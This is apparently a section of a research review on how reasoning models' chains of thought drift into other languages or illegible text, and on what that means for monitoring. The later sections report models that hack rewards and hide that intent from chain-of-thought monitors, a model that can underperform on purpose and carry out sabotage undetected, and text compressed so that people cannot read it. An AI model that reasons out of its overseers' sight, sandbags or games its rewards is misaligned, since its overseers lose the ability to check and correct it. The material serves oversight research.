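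The language switches in QwQ's reasoning suggest several causes, and not all of the switches help with mathematics. Many were short English phrases or technical terms, such as "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Others were stock expressions like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which may come from the format of earlier training examples. Sometimes the model changed language entirely when it got stuck, but it usually still failed to solve the problem.

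### When reasoning falls back into English

The strongest evidence that switching helps comes from models that stop using the prompt's language altogether, which *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls "cross-lingual collapse". The experiments used GRPO to train three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, translated into five languages. The reward depended only on the answer. Each cell below gives the accuracy gain in percentage points, then the share of words still in the prompt's language after training.

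| Prompts | OLMo-2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3; 0.3% | +7.4; 94.1% | +1.3; 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4; 2.3% | +6.6; 96.4% | +7.5; 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9; 14.3% | +14.5; 82.4% | +3.5; 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2; 1.4% | +16.3; 84.1% | +31.7; 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | +37.8; 0.3% | +17.1; 0.3% | +4.9; 99.3% |

Seven of the fifteen runs collapsed into English: all five with OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, plus Llama in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai. Their accuracy rose by 33 points on average, compared with 8 in the other runs. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch to English and a sharp rise in accuracy both happened between about steps 100 and 250. By the end of the run, 97 per cent of the words were English.

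The results are less consistent than the paper's summary, which describes a universal drift that is mild in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean and severe in Thai and Ukrainian. Qwen kept reasoning almost entirely in Ukrainian, while OLMo collapsed even in Chinese. Large gains also did not require collapse. Llama gained nearly as much in Thai, where it mostly kept reasoning in the language, as in Ukrainian, where it did not.

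A larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, gives a better idea of where the gains came from. Before training, it solved 82 per cent of the problems in English but only 50 per cent in Chinese. After GRPO on Chinese prompts, it solved 83 per cent of the Chinese versions while reasoning in English. This is close to its original English score, which is what we would expect if training mainly taught it to treat a Chinese problem as an English one. The paper also cites an overlap in which problems were solved: 95.7 per cent of those solved from Chinese prompts were also solved from English prompts. This is weak evidence, because the overlap was already 93.7 per cent before training.

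Another possible explanation is that the answer checker rejected more correct answers in Thai or Ukrainian, for example because the model formatted them differently. English would then have earned more reward even if the reasoning was no better. A strict checker once rejected most of a model's correct Japanese answers. The reported results don't include the checker's error rate for each language. Rewarding Llama for staying in Ukrainian lowered its accuracy by 7 to 9 points, as expected if English helped with the task, but a faulty checker could produce the same loss.

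In these runs, an answer-only reward pushes the model toward whichever language it reasons in best, which for most current models is English. Evaluators usually read English best too, so the reward does not push the model toward text that its overseers cannot judge. A developer with an English-language monitor may find the collapsed model easier to oversee, but a Ukrainian user can no longer follow its reasoning.

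### What makes collapse more likely

Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages when training on easier ones does not. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94 per cent of its words in Korean on that test. When the training set also included harder problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5 per cent. Accuracy on MATH500 was 46.7 per cent with the harder problems and 27.1 per cent without them. Supervised training on Korean solutions to the same problems kept the reasoning in Korean but reached only 30.9 per cent accuracy. The two methods differ in more than language, so not all of that 16-point difference is a benefit of English.

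When Llama trained on Ukrainian problems with unrestricted sampling, Ukrainian almost disappeared. When the experimenters sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 80 per cent of the probability, 82 per cent of the words stayed Ukrainian, but accuracy was 64 per cent instead of 71. This is direct evidence that sampling, which the odds formula leaves out, affects whether a language can take over.

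The 7-billion-parameter OLMo collapsed despite its size, losing nearly all its Korean and Chinese, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept more than 90 per cent of its words in either language. The mix of languages in pretraining seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

The switch to English also carried over to general knowledge. On Korean multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model trained on harder mathematics wrote only 23 per cent of its words in Korean, compared with 72 per cent for the version trained on GSM8K alone. The first model was only 1.9 points more accurate, and it had come to reason in English by default even on questions where this helped little.

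Rewarding accuracy does not always make a model switch language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, started with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 traces, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning on Greek reasoning, the models used the language of the question about 98 per cent of the time. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen model further with a reward for accuracy, and it still reasoned in Greek on 98.2 per cent of items.

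The odds formula suggests two reasons why GRPO did not bring English back. The fine-tuned models scored about as well reasoning in Greek as the originals had in English, so English offered no clear gain. English had also become rare, so GRPO had few chances to reinforce it. Longer training on harder problems might still bring it back, but the result shows that rewarding only the answer does not necessarily return a model to its original language once it has learned to reason well in another.

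### Mixing languages or using a stronger one

Evidence from more languages also suggests that the choice of language matters more than mixing itself. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 prompt languages, 18 subjects and logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty. Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and mixing generally increased with difficulty and in scientific and technical subjects. Models usually switched back to the prompt's language for the final answer. This is consistent with a reward that scores only the answer, although ordinary fine-tuning on final answers could also have taught them to switch back.

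Wang and colleagues measured language mixing by entropy, which is zero when a model uses one language and high when it divides its text among several. A model that answers every Arabic question in English also scores zero, so low entropy does not show that a model is using the prompt's language.

Forcing the reasoning into a particular script also changed accuracy. For Hindi prompts, requiring the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent in relative terms, depending on the model. Arabic and Japanese prompts also benefited from Latin or Chinese characters. For these three languages, reasoning in the prompt's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese, however, accuracy fell when the script did not match the prompt. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them, which would be surprising if mixing itself were the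 main benefit.

The same preference appears inside the models. Wang and colleagues translated the activity of intermediate layers into the words it would produce. For Hindi prompts, those words were mostly in Latin script until the final layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in those layers and in the written reasoning. The correlations are high, but each is based on seven difficulty levels, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate even if neither causes the other.

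*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Lin and Jurgens collected 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages. English usually dominated the reasoning, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to mostly Chinese reasoning, so the strong language that reasoning collapses into is not always English. They then analysed about 80,000 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, allowing for differences between models, languages and questions.

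Responses mostly in English had 1.9 times the odds of being correct as responses mostly in the prompt's language. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 66 per cent. Among mixed responses, using the right word in the other language and balancing the languages more evenly were associated with correct answers, while frequent alternation was associated with wrong ones. A long passage in English followed by one in Swahili therefore seems better than a change every few words, although switching density had no clear effect in the earlier collection. These are associations, and a model may alternate more because its reasoning is already confused.

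Lin and Jurgens also tried to teach better switching. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning changed almost nothing. Training on translation into English, with no reasoning, made the model reason in English more often and choose words more accurately. Accuracy rose by 2.26 points in the four languages with the least data. We would again expect this if switching works mainly by moving a problem into a language the model handles better.

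### Training the switch on purpose

Some developers now train models to switch languages between reasoning and answering. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) found that English reasoning beat Korean reasoning even on Korean prompts. It describes a model for Korean customers that was trained to reason in English and answer in Korean.

In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their KO-REAson models, which they presented at a 2026 conference, to mix languages within their reasoning. The models reason mostly in English but keep Korean names, quotations and key terms to avoid losing the question's meaning in translation. Qwen3-32B generated the training examples, and Son and colleagues kept those in which 5 to 20 per cent of the characters were Korean. The training was supervised, so the mixture was a design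 choice rather than a result of reward.

| Reasoning language | Mathematics, Gemma 4B | Korean culture, Gemma 4B | Mathematics, Kanana 8B | Korean culture, Kanana 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 50.3 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Korean | 25.6 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 74.6 |

Korean-only reasoning was far worse at mathematics in both models. The mixture beat English on questions about Korean language and culture, where translating a term can lose information, but in mathematics it did better than English with one model and worse with the other. Each figure comes from a single evaluation. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the random seed in the Greek experiments, the score moved by 7.7 points, the same as the mixture's lead over English in mathematics on Gemma. Keeping some Korean plausibly helps, especially on cultural questions, but these results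 do not establish by how much.

In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to let a model find the language it reasons best in. They started from Qwen3-4B, which reasoned only in English, and taught it to choose among 13 languages. In the first quarter of reinforcement learning, an extra reward favoured languages that appeared less often. After that, a response earned a bonus if another response in the same language was correct.

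English fell to or below the level of the other languages, then became dominant again. The final model scored only 0.1 to 1.1 points higher than ordinary GRPO on three mathematics tests, so the temporary shift away from English helped little. However, when the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 attempted each of 30 competition problems once in each of 12 other languages, it solved 40 per cent of them at least once, compared with 33 per cent for 12 attempts in English. Its average accuracy was lower in the other languages, and about half of those attempts drifted out of the requested language.

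The bonus favours whichever language is common, so the return to English may not show that English works best. Suppose a group of eight has five English responses and one each in French, Thai and Korean, and each response has a 30 per cent chance of being right. For any English response, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the other four is correct. The French response can never earn the bonus because no other response is in French. English probably needed some advantage to get ahead, but the reward would then have enlarged its lead even if that advantage was slight.

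### Which cause fits which result

Two of the four possible causes of a language shift account for most of these results. The new language helps with the task, or nothing in the reward keeps the model from switching languages.

| Result | Best explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Ukrainian, Thai and other languages collapses into English | English helps solve the task | Fairly high, though checker errors could contribute |
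| QwQ loses accuracy on MATH500 when held to Chinese | English terms help solve the task | Moderate |
| QwQ switches to English on Gaokao problems and does worse | A habit persists because the reward ignores language | Moderate |
| Mixed responses rise to 100% in a small model | Mixing may help at first, then spread without further benefit | Low |
| Greek reasoning survives further training | English offers little benefit and rarely appears | Moderate |
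| The ExpLang model returns to English | English helps, and the language bonus adds to its lead | Moderate |

A biased evaluator is the least likely explanation for the switching in most of these experiments, because the answer checker had no access to the reasoning. Bias could still matter indirectly if a model formats its answers differently in different languages. The experiments cannot test whether a model would change language to hide something, since none of them penalised the content of the reasoning.

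## Measuring drift into text that readers cannot follow

A model that switches from Korean to English still writes text that English speakers can read, but training can also produce text that no group of people uses, with broken grammar or familiar words in new senses. This is harder to measure than a change of language because a language detector has no category for a private code. The best early measurements come from a translation game in which researchers had a correct version of every message.

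### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained two small translation models together. The first translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German given the English. Nothing scores the English itself, just as nothing scores a chain of thought when the reward depends only on the answer.

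Both models had learned to translate from TED talks, and the game used picture captions. The table gives BLEU scores for both stages.

| Training in the game | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a fluency reward | 23.6 | 27.7 |
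| Both, with fluency and picture rewards | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. Most of the improvement did not require drift, since training only the second model improved the German by 6 points and left the English unchanged.

For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second model still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English contained "child". No training example linked the two words, so the pair of models had developed this meaning during the game.

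### Why fluent text can lose its meaning

The fluency reward in the table is the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. It made the messages look much more like English, but it restored grammar better than content. On TED talk sentences, the model trained on the task alone produced "to" in 22 per cent of the cases where the correct translation contained it. Adding the fluency reward raised this to 55 per cent. The equivalent figure for nouns rose only from 38 to 39 per cent, and for adjectives it fell from 32 to 21 per cent.

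In the example of the man in the black jacket, the fluency reward changed the message to "a old man in a jacket looking on the table". Both this message and the German translation lost the colour, which the garbled message had preserved.

A fluency score has this weakness because it depends only on the message. "A punk is sitting on a rock" is good English whether the French describes a punk or a child. The KL penalty is stricter because it uses the probability of an output given the prompt. A frozen French-to-English model would assign a low probability to "punk" as a translation of "enfant".

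To address this problem, Lee and colleagues added a reward for English messages that a separate image-retrieval model could match to the captioned photograph. Combined with the fluency reward, this brought the English closest to its original quality, and they found no cases like "punk" in those runs. The picture reward did little on its own. It also needs a photograph for every sentence, and most reasoning has no similar outside record of its intended meaning.

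### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) looked for a remedy that needs no pictures or extra text. They distinguished three kinds of drift. In structural drift, grammar disappears, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning. In functional drift, an agent's words no longer match its actions, as when it agrees to one trade and makes another.

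Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps, and begin again.

The method relies on the student learning regular patterns sooner than odd ones, so that brief imitation transfers the teacher's progress without some of its odd patterns. In most cycles, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

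Lu and colleagues first tried this in a simple game. A sender describes an object with five properties, using one word for each, and a receiver reconstructs the object. The accuracy of the sender's words and the pair's success rate both began at about 65 per cent. Ordinary training raised the success rate above the accuracy of the words, so the receiver was recovering some properties from incorrect words. Seeded iterated learning raised both scores further.

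In the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level. Mixing in the original training data also stopped the drift when that data had enough weight, but the German score was then 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

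In these runs, Lu and colleagues passed the error signal from the second model back into the first instead of using policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The English still drifted, so the cause seems to be the objective more than the algorithm. When they stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and returned to ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. A model that has stayed readable for a long time can therefore still drift once the restraint is removed.

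### A definition of drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller extended this research to reasoning models in October 2026. They define drift by comparing a policy with human writers. Write H for the distribution of reasoning z and answers y that people would produce for a prompt x. The drift of a policy π is then

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( H(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Nobody can calculate H, so the formula is useful for proofs but not for direct measurement. The theorems assume that people and models give every possible output at least a tiny probability.

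The first theorem is that a reward that depends only on the answer puts no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model increases drift without limit and never lowers the expected reward.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning does have a limit, because the model must keep fitting a fixed set of examples at least as well as it did at the start. That limit may be enormous. It grows with the largest ratio between the probability that people give a text and the text's probability under the distribution of the training examples. If people were ten times more likely to choose each token of a 30-token text than that distribution implies, the ratio for that text would be 10³⁰.

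According to the third theorem, loosening any cap on drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't both prevent drift and maximise reward, which would make it harder to keep the reasoning of the most capable models readable.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem holds under this definition, but the definition covers answers as well as reasoning. Drift therefore grows when a model becomes more certain of the right answer, even if it reasons in plain English throughout.

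Suppose people answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time. A policy copies the reasoning of people who got it right when it gives the right answer, and of people who got it wrong when it gives a wrong one. It only changes how often each happens. If its error rate is e, its drift is

0.7 × log( 0.7 / (1 − e) ) + 0.3 × log( 0.3 / e )

| Error rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
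| 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 1.46 |
| 0.01% | 2.15 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate eventually adds about 0.69 nats, and the total has no upper limit. Yet every chain of thought is still text that a person might have written, and it has its usual meaning.

The definition can also assign a low drift to a policy that often writes gibberish. A policy that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces nonsense the other half has a drift of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. By this measure, it has drifted less than the fully readable policy that is right 99 per cent of the time. The formula averages over what people write, so drift increases when the policy stops producing human text, but it is insensitive to what the policy writes instead.

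Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that a change in the answers is still language drift even if the reasoning stays the same. Their example is a task that people usually get wrong. If a policy keeps writing the faulty reasoning that people write but follows it with correct answers, the reasoning can no longer mean what it used to.

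The reply works for a policy that keeps the same mixture of sound and faulty reasoning. But a policy can also improve by writing sound reasoning more often, as the one in the table does. This is possible even when people very rarely succeed. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that reproduces those solutions 99 per cent of the time has a drift of 4.6 nats, and its reasoning is as readable as theirs.

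We can resolve the difficulty by splitting the total divergence into the sum of two parts, the divergence of the answers and the average divergence of the reasoning given the answer. The second part is zero in every row of the table. If "drift" referred only to that part, a policy could get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward without drifting, and the third theorem would fail.

Keeping reasoning readable may still reduce performance in practice. A model might need ideas that ordinary language expresses clumsily, or more steps than its token limit allows in full sentences. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that a reward for consistent language reduced R1's performance, but they have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally. In the translation game, the fluency reward and seeded iterated learning both reduced drift and improved the German. Those networks were tiny, so the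 result may not apply to current models, but it shows that limiting drift doesn't always lower task performance.

### Asking outside readers to finish the reasoning

The first theorem shows only that a reward that scores just the answer permits drift. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift happens when a task is new to the model. If a model can succeed by doing more of what it already does, the argument of *RL's Razor* implies that it should stay close to its starting point. If it has to discover new behaviour, it may also pick up new ways of writing.

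They tested this on the GSM8K word problems with three base models: Llama-3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the answer, and five times by supervised learning on written solutions. The five runs of each type used different random seeds. The reinforcement learning used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 per cent of its length. Three small instruction-following models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the original model's final answer. A guess earned credit if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. For example, a reader that sees that Sarah spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens can predict "16" before the text gives the total. The test adapts earlier designs, including one from *Measuring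 Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. In that paper, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether a weaker model can continue a stronger one's partial reasoning. They also measure length, repetition and backtracking, which can make reasoning hard to follow even when every sentence is clear.

In the table, a negative readability score means readers did worse on reasoning from reinforcement learning than on reasoning from supervised training. The "other runs" readers were models trained the same way from the same base model, with different seeds.

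| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Outside readers | Other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. The base models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, but the reward scoring used only the last answer. Qwen could therefore gain much of its reward by learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning was less readable than Qwen's, as Sullivan and Koller had predicted.

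Differences in accuracy do not explain the result. Among checkpoints with similar accuracy, the scores for outside readers were −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01.

The size of the effect is less clear because each score is the area between two curves, which depends on the units of the horizontal axis. The calculation probably treats each cut as one unit, which would make −0.24 an average difference of about 3 percentage points, not 24. If the axis instead ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's +0.56 would require an average difference of 62 points, which is unlikely because readers can hardly guess the answer from the early fragments.

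The example traces also suggest mild drift. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning called a $100 grooming bill "the total cost of the dog". Another of its solutions contained "2 - 25 = 23", where a person would write 25 − 2. A Gemma model wrote that the first 15 minutes of a traffic jam "is 30 cars". A person can follow most of this, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it is much easier to follow than the illegible reasoning found in some frontier models.

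The test may also measure things other than readability. A solution that begins by restating the question will reveal its answer later than one that starts with the calculation, even if both are clear. Several of the Llama examples contain such restatements. Readers may have been more familiar with the style of the supervised solutions, since GSM8K is widely used. Because the test compares two kinds of training, part of the difference could also come from supervised training making the text clearer than it was before.

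The link to novelty is tentative because it rests on only three models. Qwen differed from the other two in size, pretraining and its much higher accuracy, as well as in how new the task was to it. A better test would be to train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Separate runs as readers

In Llama and Gemma, runs trained with reinforcement learning read each other less well than supervised runs did. At similar accuracy, the scores in the last column of the table were −0.15 and −0.14. This gives little support to the idea that models trained with reinforcement learning share a dialect that outsiders can't follow, which would let a developer use one run to read another. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model with the same training data might still fail to monitor another run.

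A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning made the reasoning vaguer. That would make it harder for every reader to follow, including the other runs, even if no run had developed its own conventions. Comparing how well a run completes its own reasoning with how well the other runs complete it would help to separate these explanations. A large advantage for the run that wrote the reasoning would suggest that it had developed its own conventions.

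Qwen's runs became much easier for each other to read, but their readability to outside readers barely changed. Some of this is probably because the readers were better, since the reinforcement learning runs were more accurate than the supervised ones. When accuracy was similar, the advantage fell from +0.56 to +0.39. The runs may also have converged on the same habits, in which case a sibling run would be a useful monitor.

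### Unreadable reasoning in deployed models

Some commercial models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The passage includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with stray quotation marks between them, and then continues normally with "Now final code steps". Most of it is English words, so a language detector might well not flag it.

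OpenAI's earlier model o3 had similar habits. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes o3's phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". They doubt that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and think o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded the model for writing like a person.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) was the most systematic attempt to measure the problem, but its results for DeepSeek-R1 have not held up. Jose asked R1 each of 100 difficult science questions three times and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and 29 per cent of the responses scored above 7.

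In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. R1's weights are public, so several companies host it.

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.30 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

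No response in the repeat scored above 5. With about 300 responses per host, the difference in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in incorrect answers is less likely to be. The most likely explanation is that the original host set up R1 badly, and that this caused the gibberish, not R1's training. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims.

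The same fault is less likely to explain the unreadable text from OpenAI's models. nostalgebraist describes R1's gibberish as unrelated words and fragments, which could also appear in the final answer, and thinks it differs in kind from o3's odd but recurring vocabulary. On the same kind of science question, o3's reasoning typically started out unusual but readable and soon became unintelligible.

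The judge is another source of uncertainty. In the repeat, GPT-4o gave one of the highest illegibility scores to a response full of chemical notation, on the grounds that it might confuse readers who did not know the notation. Jose had also heard that the judge gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar limits in using models to judge legibility, as well as difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models. A developer who relies on such a judge should test it on difficult but clear technical writing.

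### Whether the unreadable text does any work

Unreadable text could carry information that the model uses later. It could also help only by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers, or it could be a leftover pattern with no use. Changing the text and checking how the answers change can help separate these possibilities.

| Change to the unreadable passage | It carries information | It only adds computation | It does nothing |
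|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |

Sullivan and Koller report that performance fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts of the text. This is evidence that the illegible text wasn't just a useless habit, but it doesn't show whether the text helped by carrying information or by giving the model more computation. Deletion also leaves an abrupt gap that the model would rarely have produced itself, which might reduce accuracy even if the missing words were useless. Jose still thinks that the models got some use from the illegible text, although the hosting problem weakens the evidence from R1.

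Illegible reasoning can help a model and still be less useful than readable reasoning. On the questions where R1's original reasoning was least legible, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent on the same questions in the repeat, where its reasoning was clear. Jose fairly replies that garbled reasoning may be better than none, and that a model able to use text its monitors can't read would be a concern in either case.

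In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave frontier models fixed sequences of meaningless tokens before they answered. The models used these tokens to do extra computation, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. The tokens contain no hidden message, so even a perfect translator would learn nothing from them about how the model reached its answer.

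Unreadable text can also carry information. The translation models used "punk" to mean "child" and still produced correct German. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted language models to compress text into a form that people could not read but other models could still mostly use. This is evidence that models can communicate through unreadable text, but not that GPT-5 or o3 was doing so.

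Sullivan and Koller replaced each chain of thought from their own small models with one of similar length from another problem. The average probability of the original answer fell by 0.34 to 0.92 in the reinforcement learning runs, so the content mattered. However, reasoning about a different problem contains misleading numbers, which could have lowered the probability even if the model had mainly needed time to compute. Neutral filler would have been a better replacement. The models' original reasoning was also mostly readable, so the result doesn't show what the stranger passages in larger models do.

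### Readable reasoning that reveals little

A chain of thought can get a high readability score even if an overseer can't tell from it how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought affected the final answer, then tested whether the text alone was enough to identify the important steps. This worked reasonably well for incorrect answers but hardly at all for correct ones.

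Monitoring can be easier when a task requires the model to write out its reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests that included clues models could use to reach an answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This suggests that a monitor can still work despite some odd wording, as long as the essential steps remain visible.

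More recent models may reveal less in their chains of thought without the text becoming harder to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary text that looked unrelated. A partial-trace test or a legibility judge would not detect information that such a model leaves out of its chain of thought.

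## What happens when a monitor's verdict enters the reward

A developer who finds incriminating reasoning in a chain of thought may want to penalise it by reducing the policy's reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The policy can avoid the penalty by behaving well, by reasoning in text that the monitor can't interpret, or by misbehaving without mentioning it. Experiments have produced all three outcomes, but policies omit incriminating reasoning much more often than they encode it.

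### Cheating that disappears from the text

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass without solving the problem. Passing a task this way is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designers intended. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning model's chain of thought and caught far more of the hacking than a monitor that saw only the reasoning model's actions and outputs.

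Baker and colleagues then put the monitor's verdict into the reward. With enough training, the policy still hacked at a significant rate, but it hid its intent and the monitor stopped catching it. This result doesn't show that the policy had learned a code. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that the incriminating reasoning disappeared, but nobody had shown that the remaining text carried hidden information the policy needed for the hack.

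Many hacks need no written reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a small model learned to copy a hint in the prompt instead of solving the mathematics problem, and failed when the experimenters removed or replaced the hint. Copying requires no intermediate steps, so a policy loses nothing by not mentioning it. According to *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), models that learn to hack through reinforcement learning mention the hack inconsistently, and generally only in passing.

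Penalising outputs that mention cheating can train a model to routinely leave out what it at first left out only occasionally. Suppose GRPO compares four outputs that all cheat and earn 1 point each, and the monitor deducts that point from the three that mention the cheating. The rewards are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, so GRPO makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. It can't favour honest work here because all four outputs cheat.

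Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during training of Anthropic's Mythos model. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research warns that future models could partly inherit obfuscated reasoning if their training starts with these models' chains of thought.

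### Information gap and elicitation error

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a monitor might misjudge reasoning that does contain the evidence. In the paper's model, a prompt x leads to a chain of thought z, and the two together lead to an output o. The monitor sees only x and z and has to predict a property y of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

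We can think of the monitor as first predicting the output from the reasoning and then judging that output. Write q for its prediction of the output and v for its judgment. The policy's actual behaviour is π and the correct judgment is g. The two errors are

information gap = average of KL( π(o | x, z) ‖ q(o | x, z) )

elicitation error = average of KL( g(y | x, o) ‖ v(y | x, o) )

A monitor that can't read Kazakh has a large information gap when the policy reasons in Kazakh. A monitor that understands every word but accepts a bad excuse has an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues prove that, compared with an ideal monitor that sees the same reasoning,

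loss of accuracy ≤ √( 2 × (information gap + elicitation error) )

The proof compares the two monitors' joint predictions of the output and the property. The KL divergence between these predictions equals the sum of the two errors. Ignoring the output and keeping only the verdict can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between the verdicts is at most that sum. Pinsker's inequality, which uses the divergence between two sets of probabilities to limit how far they can differ, then turns this into a limit on the loss of accuracy. The bound is loose, and errors totalling 0.5 nats allow a loss of 100 percentage points. It is therefore more useful for sorting failures than for predicting a monitor's accuracy.

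If the policy itself acts as the monitor, q equals π and the information gap is zero, because the policy can use any private meaning in the text to predict its own output. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor. The result holds only if the policy makes the same predictions when monitoring as when answering, and a prompt asking for a verdict may not achieve this. The policy might also judge badly or dishonestly, and both count as elicitation error.

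Neither error covers omission, because even an ideal monitor can't detect what the reasoning leaves out. Anwar and colleagues measure the reasoning's contribution by *conditional mutual information*, I(y; z | x), which is how much reading the chain of thought z reduces uncertainty about the property y once the prompt x is known. The ideal monitor's gain in accuracy over one that sees only the prompt is at most √( 2 × I(y; z | x) ), so the gain is zero if the reasoning adds no information about the property.

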